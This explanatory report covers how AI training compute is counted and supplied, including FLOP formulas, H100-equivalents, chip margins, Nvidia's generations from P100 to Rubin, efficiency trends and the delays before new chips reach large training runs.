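# How chip generations and chip makers' margins set the supply of AI training compute

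## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or addition of numbers with fractions. Training the largest language models takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), and nearly all of this arithmetic happens on specialised processors called accelerators or AI chips. The five largest designers of these chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI. About half came from the American company Nvidia.

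The size of the biggest training runs depends on how much faster each new family of chips is than the one before, how many chips the factories can make, and how much money developers can spend. Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to make. Whether lower prices would lead to bigger training runs depends on whether developers lack the money for compute that exists or have the money for compute that hasn't been made yet.

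### What an accelerator does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which software feeds the model a batch of text and computes its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then measures the error and runs a backward pass, working back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly. The software repeats these steps until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

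Almost all of the work in both passes is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of those multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor has relatively few powerful cores, suited to doing one thing after another. An accelerator uses much of its silicon for many small units that multiply and add in parallel.

An accelerator's arithmetic units need numbers to work on, so it also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips mounted beside the processor. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so thousands of them each handle part of the model or part of the text and exchange results over fast links many times a minute. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from its memory or from other chips.

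Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Grunewald and Phenicie point out in *How AI Chips Are Made* that GPUs still have features for other work, such as genomics. Google's equivalent, the TPU (tensor processing unit), is designed more narrowly for deep learning operations.

### Who supplies it

An accelerator passes through a chain of companies before it is used in a training run. The first is the designer, which decides what the chip will do and produces a blueprint of its circuits. Grunewald and Phenicie say this takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip. Nvidia and AMD design chips to sell to anyone, while Google and Amazon design custom chips mainly for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading designer in China. Designers of custom chips often hire other firms to help. Google decides the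 overall architecture of a TPU and leaves the physical design and factory orders to Broadcom, while Amazon works with two smaller firms, Marvell and Alchip.

Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips. It prints the circuits in hundreds of steps onto silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, which are then cut into rectangular dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor dies into a single unit. This last step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Both the foundry and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features.

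The finished accelerators go to server assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into machines with eight chips to a box or, for Nvidia's more recent products, 72 to a rack. Nvidia also sells some complete servers itself. Most of the machines end up with cloud companies. The largest of these (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers, and the newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. The AI developer that trains the model comes last in the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so fewer sellers take a profit between the factory and its training runs.

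### The formula

Four numbers give the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it ran without delays. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other, and sometimes break.

Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, was the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Its peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A training run of three and a half months, or about 9.2 million seconds, would therefore use 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 dates from July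 2025, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger.

The formula also has a legal use, because the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above a threshold of training compute. In its guidelines on the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 50% utilisation instead of 40% would raise the total for the run on 100,000 chips by a quarter, to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which suggests that such figures are only approximate.

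One can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters on 62 trillion tokens would take the 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the example. Outsiders use whichever formula they have the inputs for. If they know both the chips and the model, they can check one estimate against the other.

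Neither formula specifies which operations count as training. The European Commission counts everything that contributes to the finished model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety evaluations do not count, nor do failed experiments that contribute only to the researchers' knowledge. A developer can therefore use a very large number of chips for research without adding to any model's official training compute.

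### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's peak FLOP/s depends on how many bits represent each number. More bits make numbers more precise but require more circuitry and memory. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's peak speed. The H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, and increasingly to 8 or even 4, as they have found ways to train and run models with less precise numbers.

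This makes comparisons easy to get wrong. If the developer in the example switched the whole run to 8-bit arithmetic and kept utilisation at 40%, the count would rise to 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with no new chips and no extra time. The larger number is correct under the European Commission's rules, which count every operation equally whatever its format. The model might not be any better, though, because each operation would be less exact. Similarly, a change of format may account for a factor of two in a claim that one chip is "four times faster" than another.

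Analysts need a common unit to add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of accelerator shipments, uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent.

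The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 improves on the H100 mainly by having 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80, yet each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. Similarly, 72 accelerators in one tightly connected rack count for little more than 72 of the same chips spread over nine separate boxes, though a large model runs far better on the rack. Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper.

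The gap can be large. In a November 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared the world's 8-bit computing power with its capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks. Over one year, the 8-bit figure grew 2.6 times and the inference figure 4.6 times. The gap is probably smaller for training than for inference, because a chip that processes a big batch of text at once can reuse each number it fetches from memory many times. But part of modern training has the model generate huge numbers of attempts at a task and reinforces the good ones, and generating those attempts is inference. For the largest runs, the H100-equivalent is a fair first approximation, though it will tend to understate the capacity of newer chips whose makers concentrated on improving memory and links.

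### Stock, flow and the single run

People use the word "compute" for quantities that differ by orders of magnitude. One of these is the stock, which is all the computing power in existence at a given moment. Epoch AI estimates that the stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since some chips are much weaker than an H100 and others much stronger. The estimate adds up deliveries without subtracting chips that have broken down or gone out of service, and a delivered chip may sit for a while before anyone plugs it in, so the computing power in use is somewhat smaller.

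The flow is what the designers sell in a period, usually a quarter or a year. More than 10 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents date from 2025. Epoch AI estimates in its entry on TPU shipments that Broadcom shipped around 800,000 TPUs for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. When demand jumps, it has to be met from the flow, because the chips in the stock already have owners and are mostly in use.

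A single training run uses only a small fraction of either. The 100,000 H100s in the example are half a percent of the stock at the end of 2025. If the entire stock could run as one machine at 40% utilisation, it would finish the three-and-a-half-month run in about 13 hours. The rest of the chips serve users, run experiments, or belong to companies that train no large models. Ownership is a poor guide to use because developers rent so much of the compute they run on. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

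### The money account and the factory account

This report uses four terms for the cost and price of chips. The price of a chip is what its final buyer pays for it. Production cost is what the seller spends to have it made, including the silicon, memory and packaging. Gross margin is the share of the price left after subtracting production cost, but before subtracting research and other overheads. All-in cost is what the owner pays for a working chip, including its share of servers, networking, the building, power supply and cooling.

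A chip's price equals its production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin). Epoch AI applies this formula to Broadcom, whose gross margin on TPUs it estimates at roughly 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500.

The money account of a training run is

training compute = budget × compute per dollar

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company took in $100 billion for 4 million chips of the H100's generation, which works out at $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, and each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed. Over three and a half months at 40% utilisation, each dollar yields about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $2.5 billion again yields 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

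This sum charges the full price of the chips to one run, although they will keep working for years afterwards. A developer that rents chips pays only for the months it uses, so its budget is far smaller and its compute per dollar far higher. Either convention works as long as the budget and the compute per dollar both follow it. The sum also leaves out the cost of everything around the chip. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip. At that rate, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 working chips, excluding the cost of a building.

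Epoch AI measures compute per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the accelerators sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. To compare performance across number formats, it multiplies each operation by its number of bits. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or close to 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is roughly double the figure for the H100 in the example.

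The factory account leaves dollars out altogether:

training compute = silicon area made × FLOP/s per unit of area × share used in the run × time

As before, peak capacity has to be multiplied by utilisation to get the operations that the chips actually perform. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The H100's processor die measures about 800 square millimetres, so at the upper figure the year's shipments contain 1.6 billion square millimetres of good silicon. Each square millimetre delivers about 1.25 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which gives the year's output a peak of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A run on 100,000 chips uses 5% of that capacity. At 40% utilisation over 9.2 million seconds, it performs 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, the same total as before.

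The two accounts must agree for a run that has already happened, since they describe the same chips. They can differ in forecasts and hypotheticals, usually because of the seller's margin, which affects compute per dollar but isn't part of the factory account. Suppose Nvidia halved its price. In the money account, $2.5 billion would now buy 200,000 chips, and the run would double to 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the factory account, the year's output would still be 2 million of the same chips, so the run could double only if its share rose from 5% to 10%, leaving 100,000 fewer chips for everybody else. One developer might manage that, but developers as a whole could not double their runs until the factories made more chips, however far the price fell.

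The factory account is also incomplete, because it does not include a budget. Its formula accepts any share for a future run and does not show whether a developer could pay for it.

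## What a new chip generation adds

In the factory account, factories supply the silicon area and chip designers determine the FLOP/s per unit of area, which they raise mainly by releasing new generations of chips.

A generation is a family of chips that share an architecture, meaning the design of the arithmetic units, the number formats they accept and how data reaches them. Nvidia names its architectures after scientists. The P100 uses Pascal, the V100 Volta, the A100 Ampere, the H100 Hopper and the B200 Blackwell. Rubin comes after Blackwell.

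A mid-cycle refresh keeps the architecture and changes some of the parts. Nvidia's H200, for example, is an H100 with more and faster memory. The B300 is a bigger change from the B200, with more memory and about one and a half times the 4-bit speed, but almost the same 16-bit speed. Nvidia made room by removing most of the 64-bit arithmetic units, which some scientists need but AI developers don't. The border between a refresh and a generation is partly a convention. For example, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which compiles data on 102 Nvidia chips, lists the B300's family, Blackwell Ultra, as a separate architecture.

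A manufacturing process is the foundry's method of making transistors, and it changes on a different schedule from chip generations. A new process fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC names its processes after lengths in nanometres, although the names no longer match any measured feature. A new chip generation often uses a new process, but it doesn't have to. Hopper chips use TSMC's 4N process, and Blackwell chips use 4NP, a refinement of 4N.

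The table lists the main chip of each Nvidia generation since 2016, two refreshes, and recent chips from Google and Amazon. Peak speeds are in 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most of the 16-bit peaks come from Epoch AI's hardware data, and most of the other specifications come from the chip makers. The Rubin figures are the ones Nvidia has announced.

| Chip | Year | Process | Processor dies (mm²) | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | HBM | Power (W) | Price |
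|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 1 × 610 | 0.02 | – | – | 16 GB, 0.7 TB/s | 300 | $5,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 1 × 815 | 0.12 | – | – | 16 GB, 0.9 TB/s | 300 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1 × 826 | 0.31 | 0.62 (integers) | – | 40 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 400 | $15,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 1 × 814 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – | 80 GB, 3.3 TB/s | 700 | $34,000 |
| H200 (refresh) | 2024 | 4N | 1 × 814 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 700 | – |
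| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 2 × about 800 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | 1,000 | about $37,000 |
| B300 (refresh) | 2025 | 4NP | 2 × about 800 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 270 GB, 8 TB/s | 1,100 | about $42,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 × about 800 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB, 22 TB/s | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | – | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 192 GB, 7.4 TB/s | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | – | – | 0.67 | 1.3 | – | 96 GB, 2.9 TB/s | – | – |
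| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 3 nm | – | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 GB, 4.9 TB/s | – | – |

Prices are per chip, without the server. They are estimates, because Nvidia publishes no official prices for chips like these. The last two prices are for the GB200 and GB300, versions that Nvidia combines with its own central processor, and are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar. The peak performance figures are optimistic because Nvidia calculates them at the chip's boost clock, a speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

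### Where the gains come from

The biggest jump in the table, from the P100 to the V100, came from a new kind of arithmetic unit called the tensor core. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one clock cycle. Each tensor core in the V100 multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds a third grid, which amounts to 64 of these multiply-and-add operations per cycle. Peak 16-bit speed rose about six times in little more than a year, on a die only a third larger. The gain from introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain, though later generations have widened them.

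Denser transistors leave room for more arithmetic units. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die. The H100's peak 16-bit throughput is 3.2 times the A100's, a much larger increase than in transistor count. The H100 has 22% more processing blocks, each block does twice as many tensor operations per cycle, and the clock runs about 30% faster, which together give the 3.2-fold increase (1.22 × 2 × 1.3).

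Another way to make a faster chip is to use more silicon. A lithography machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the H100's die nearly fills that area. Nvidia therefore put two large dies into one package for Blackwell, with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. Nvidia had sold two-die products before, such as the K80 of 2014, but a much slower switch connected their dies.

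Some of the silicon on a die goes unused. The H100's design contains 18,432 ordinary cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 of them switched on. Defects are common on dies this large, and the spare cores let Nvidia sell dies that have a few.

Smaller number formats raise the peak too. The H100 was the first Nvidia chip with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the B200 was the first with 4-bit. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed, but designers can depart from this rule. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Trainium3 has the same peak at both. Trainium3's gain over Trainium2 also depends on the format. Its peak is nearly twice as high at 8 bits but no higher at 16.

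Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the long run. The P100 could do about 30 16-bit operations for every byte it read from its HBM. The H100 can do about 300, so it has to reuse each number far more often to avoid waiting for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth have doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, compared with 1.4 years for 16-bit speed. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, put the doubling time for bandwidth at four years, plus or minus one.

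The newest chips depart from this pattern. The B200 does about 280 operations per byte, and Rubin would do about 180, based on its announced figures. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth has recently grown two- to threefold per generation, but that latency, the delay before the first data arrives, has not improved at all. Latency matters most in inference, including inference during training, because the model generates text one token at a time.

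Faster links between chips can let a training run use more of each chip's peak performance, though they don't raise the peak itself. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, an A100 exchanges data with other chips in its own server at 600 gigabytes per second, but servers exchange data with each other at only 25. Developers therefore split a model so that the chips exchanging the most data are in the same server, usually in a group of eight. In the rack-scale version of Blackwell, the fast links connect 72 chips, at twice the H100's rate of 900 gigabytes per second. This gives developers more ways to split a large model without leaving chips idle.

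### From the H100 to the B200

The B200's 16-bit peak is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2.3 times the H100's 0.99 × 10¹⁵. The GB200, which runs at higher power, reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵, or 2.5 times the H100's peak. But both Blackwell packages contain two dies, each about the same size as the H100's single die. Per die, the B200 is therefore only 1.14 times as fast as the H100, and the GB200 is 1.26 times as fast.

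The transistor counts fit this result. A Blackwell package has 208 billion transistors across two dies. Each die has 104 billion, 30% more than the H100. The 4NP process is only a refinement of 4N, so it offered no large increase in density. Most of the gain at 16 bits came from using two dies instead of one.

Blackwell therefore added far less to the world's computing power than a comparison of individual chips suggests. The 2 million H100s in the earlier example had a combined peak of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The same silicon would make 1 million Blackwell packages, with a combined peak of 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP/s as B200s or 2.5 × 10²¹ as GB200s. Switching all production to the new generation raises the combined peak by only 14% to 26%. Any larger increase requires making more silicon or training in smaller number formats.

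The gain is also different when measured per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 a GB200 gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The H100 had sold for about $30,000 in 2023, so the gain is closer to two times when measured against the price early buyers paid. Per watt of rated power, the B200's 16-bit speed is about 1.6 times the H100's. Blackwell therefore increased the compute a developer could get from a fixed budget or electricity supply by more than it increased the compute a foundry could deliver from a fixed number of wafers.

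Other generations have added much more per square millimetre. The H100's peak is 3.2 times the A100's on a die of the same size, partly because of a new process. Rubin also uses a new process, and its announced 16-bit peak is 1.6 times the GB200's, again with two large dies. Its announced 4-bit peak for training is about 3.5 times the GB200's, so buyers will hear very different figures for the move from the GB200 to Rubin.

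A longer comparison smooths out these differences. From the V100 in 2017 to the B300 in 2025, the 16-bit peak per package rose 20-fold, or about 44% a year. Silicon per package roughly doubled, so the peak per square millimetre rose about 10-fold, or 33% a year. Both chips have tensor cores and the number format is the same, so 33% is a reasonable long-run rate for the factory account, though two chips are limited evidence for a trend.

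### Long trends per chip, per dollar and per watt

Published estimates of progress per chip range from 20% to more than 60% a year, mostly because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's overview, machine learning performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Epoch AI's analysis by number format found growth of only 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, but it counts gains from tensor cores separately. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, a figure that also excludes gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats.

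Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the peak specifications of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. For the fastest GPU of each year alone, the rate is 69%. They give two reasons why their estimate is higher than Epoch AI's 36%. First, Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices of many kinds, including some that few AI developers use. Second, Epoch AI puts ordinary cores and tensor cores into separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip has one, because both kinds of core compete for space on the same die.

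Their choice better describes what buyers received, since a developer who bought a V100 would have used its tensor cores. But it makes the 62% a poor forecast, because the curve includes the 2017 jump. GPUs made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for those years, arguing that these chips handled 16-bit numbers at that speed. Even so, some of the measured growth also comes from the addition of 16-bit circuits, which future chips can't repeat.

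Performance per dollar improves more slowly because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 41% a year at 16-bit precision, which doubles it every two years. They left out about a third of their GPUs because they couldn't find reliable prices for them.

More recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. That figure gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on, while the 2.5-year figure compares successive chip generations. Epoch AI's underlying analysis covers 24 chips over 12 quarters and finds growth of 49% a year in constant dollars, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year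 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Three years of data with one large jump in the middle can't establish a new long-run rate.

The analysis prices Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, but it prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. This makes TPUs and Trainium look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. The effect on the trend is probably small, because most of the spending goes to Nvidia.

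Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that performance per watt doubles every two years. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year, so the two figures can't both be right for the same data. Del Sozzo and colleagues find faster growth for the best Nvidia GPU of each year, whose performance per watt in 16-bit arithmetic rose 55% a year. The rated power of those GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 8.6% a year, while their prices rose 23% a year. Performance per watt has therefore improved faster than performance per dollar for Nvidia's best chips.

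### What "seventeen times as much computation per dollar" compares

Based on published 16-bit peak speeds, the H100 performs 8 to 9 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. Its peak is 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 47 to 52 times the P100's 19 to 21 × 10¹², depending on the P100 version, and it cost about six times as much ($34,000 compared with $5,700). Epoch AI also says that the H100 cost six times as much, but that it "performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar."

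The difference is almost certainly due to number formats. In its hardware database, Epoch AI defines machine learning performance as a chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more. For the H100 this is the 8-bit peak of about 1,980 × 10¹² operations per second. The P100 has no faster 8-bit mode, so its entry would be the 16-bit peak of 19 × 10¹². The ratio is 104, and dividing it by the price ratio gives 17.5. Epoch AI doesn't spell out the comparison in its overview, but this calculation closely reproduces its number.

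The factor of 17 is correct for a developer who can use 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 but needed 16-bit on the P100. At the same precision on both chips, the factor is about half as large. The smaller figure is closer to Epoch AI's long-run trend of a doubling every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of about 6 over the six and a half years between the two chips.

Epoch AI counts bit-operations in whichever format gives a chip the highest result. This avoids this problem when halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, but not for the GB300, whose 4-bit peak is higher than that pattern predicts. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, but at 16 bits the factor is about 24. The GB300 also costs about 13% more than the GB200 and is no faster at 16 bits, so it is slightly worse value for 16-bit work.

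This affects the average for all chips, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. The earlier 16-bit average of 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar assumed that every chip follows the rule. Using the GB300's actual 16-bit speed lowers the average to about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

Nvidia mixes formats even more freely in its own claims. In 2024 the company presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, an example of what people call Huang's law, after its chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the figure to a comparison between the P100 at 16 bits and the B200 at 4 bits. The B200's speed also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The format change accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, so the gain without them is about 130-fold.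 The B200 also has about 2.6 times as much silicon as the P100, which reduces the gain per square millimetre at 16 bits to about 50-fold. Part of that gain came from the introduction of tensor cores.

### How much further the formats can shrink

Epoch AI says that AI number formats now have "little or no room to shrink further." This is because short numbers can take very few values. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit number has 256, a 4-bit number has 16, and a 2-bit number would have only four. To make 4 bits usable, chips store an extra number for each small block of values to set their common scale, which uses up some of the saving. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking, so they reject Huang's law as a forecast.

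One reply is that developers have not yet gained all they can from the formats that chips already support. According to Epoch AI, earlier formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Blackwell, the first Nvidia generation with 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, dates from 2024, so 4-bit arithmetic would become common around 2027 or 2028 if it follows that pattern. If the largest training runs could move from 8 bits to 4, the same B300 would do up to three times as many operations per second. Designers can also keep moving die area from longer formats to shorter ones, as Nvidia did with the B300.

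Lower-precision arithmetic can speed up training, but the real gain would be smaller than chips' peak speeds suggest. Some steps of training need more precise numbers to stay accurate, so only part of the work speeds up. A run with less precise arithmetic may also need more operations to produce an equally good model. The gain also comes only once. Going from 16 bits to 4 would make a run about four times as fast, under the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fourfold gain equals about ten months of growth.

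## How long a new generation takes to reach a training run

A faster chip adds to training compute only once a developer is using it in a training run. That can be well over a year after Nvidia announces the chip, and a report that a generation is "available" may refer to any of several dates in between.

### From announcement to model

Nvidia usually announces a generation at a conference. Some months later it makes its first production shipments, which are finished products rather than samples. Volume shipment has no agreed definition, so the table uses the quarter when the new generation first outsells the old one. Cloud companies switch on their first machines around the same time. A developer then begins a training run and later releases the model.

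The numbers in brackets are months since the announcement. Where Nvidia reports only a quarter, they run to the middle of it.

| Step | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First production shipments | Aug–Oct 2022 (6) | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 (9) | Aug–Oct 2026 (8) |
| Volume shipment | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 (9) | Feb–Apr 2025 (12) | not by October 2026 |
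| First cloud machines on | March 2023 (12) | February 2025 (11) | by November 2026 (10) |
| Early large training run begun | about September 2023 (18) | about July 2025 (16) | none known |
| Early large model released | November 2023 (20) | February 2026 (23) | none known |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own announcements. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call puts Hopper in its 13th quarter of sales, which gives the date of its first. The Rubin column counts from the Las Vegas launch described in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia published performance figures for Rubin in March 2025, so buyers knew roughly how fast it would be some 18 months before the first shipments.

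The model in the Hopper column is Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection AI trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed that takes 58 days, so the table lists a start in September. The model in the Blackwell column is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI says it trained on racks of GB200s. OpenAI had reported running early training work on such racks in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, though it didn't say for which model.

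Both models came out about 14 months after the first production shipments of their chips. If Rubin takes as long, a model trained on it would come out in November 2027. Two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and developers often don't disclose their chips, so other models may have used Hopper or Blackwell earlier.

The largest runs on a generation come later still. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 28 months after Nvidia announced Hopper. Its final training run took about 30.84 million H100-hours, or 80 days on 16,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, most of them Hopper chips. By then, more than three years after Hopper's announcement, Blackwell was already outselling it.

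The phrase "full production" is particularly confusing because a chip can be in production for half a year or more before anyone can train on it. A wafer spends months in the factory, and the chips must then be packaged, tested and assembled into racks. Nvidia had received its first Rubin silicon by November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary. Huang said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, but in July The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* still described shipments to eight cloud customers as due in the autumn.

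### Blackwell's delays

In May 2024 Huang told investors that production shipments of Blackwell would start in the quarter ending in July and that customers would have data centres running around the end of the year. In early August the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chips by three months or more. Nvidia then said it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing circuits onto a wafer, to improve the yield (the share of chips that work). Huang later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

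SemiAnalysis traced the problem to the packaging. Small silicon bridges carry signals between Blackwell's two large dies. The dies, the bridges and the layers beneath them expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package and break connections. Hopper had only one processor die, so Nvidia had not faced this problem in a product made at this volume.

Production shipments of Blackwell began in the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025, two quarters later than Huang had said in May. Blackwell reached volume production on time only by the revised schedule, though the hardware site Wccftech has since written that it was on time despite design changes.

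The racks caused a further delay. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, needs liquid cooling and links its 72 accelerators with thousands of copper cables. Server assemblers struggled with leaks, overheating and faulty connections, and did not ship racks in large numbers until spring 2025. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on them. Developers were using the racks for inference and small experiments while they worked on reliability.

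Unreliable racks disrupt training more than inference. If a machine fails during inference, the operator can send its requests to another one, but the chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop thousands of others until the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model. A new generation can therefore earn Nvidia large revenue and serve many users some time before developers use it in the largest training runs.

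### Rubin's first quarter

Rubin has had a smoother start, at least by Nvidia's account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, its first with production shipments. Hyperscalers took about a month to bring the systems into production, half as long as for Grace Blackwell, the GB200's platform. Observer reports that Rubin racks were running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle by mid-November.

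The most likely reason is that Rubin reuses Blackwell's rack, which Nvidia calls Oberon. Assemblers and cloud companies had already spent a year learning to cool, connect and repair it. With Blackwell, they had to learn a new rack while Nvidia and TSMC were still fixing a new kind of chip package.

Nvidia calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, as it did Blackwell's. That is right in dollars, since Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter and Blackwell brought in $11 billion. But Nvidia was much smaller when Blackwell launched, so Blackwell made up about 31% of its data-centre revenue that quarter, while Rubin made up less than 19%. Rubin therefore started displacing the previous generation more slowly than Blackwell did.

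The one-month figure comes from the seller and covers only hyperscalers, and "production" can mean serving customers on a few racks. A frontier training run needs thousands of racks working together for months, and nobody has published results from such a run on Rubin.

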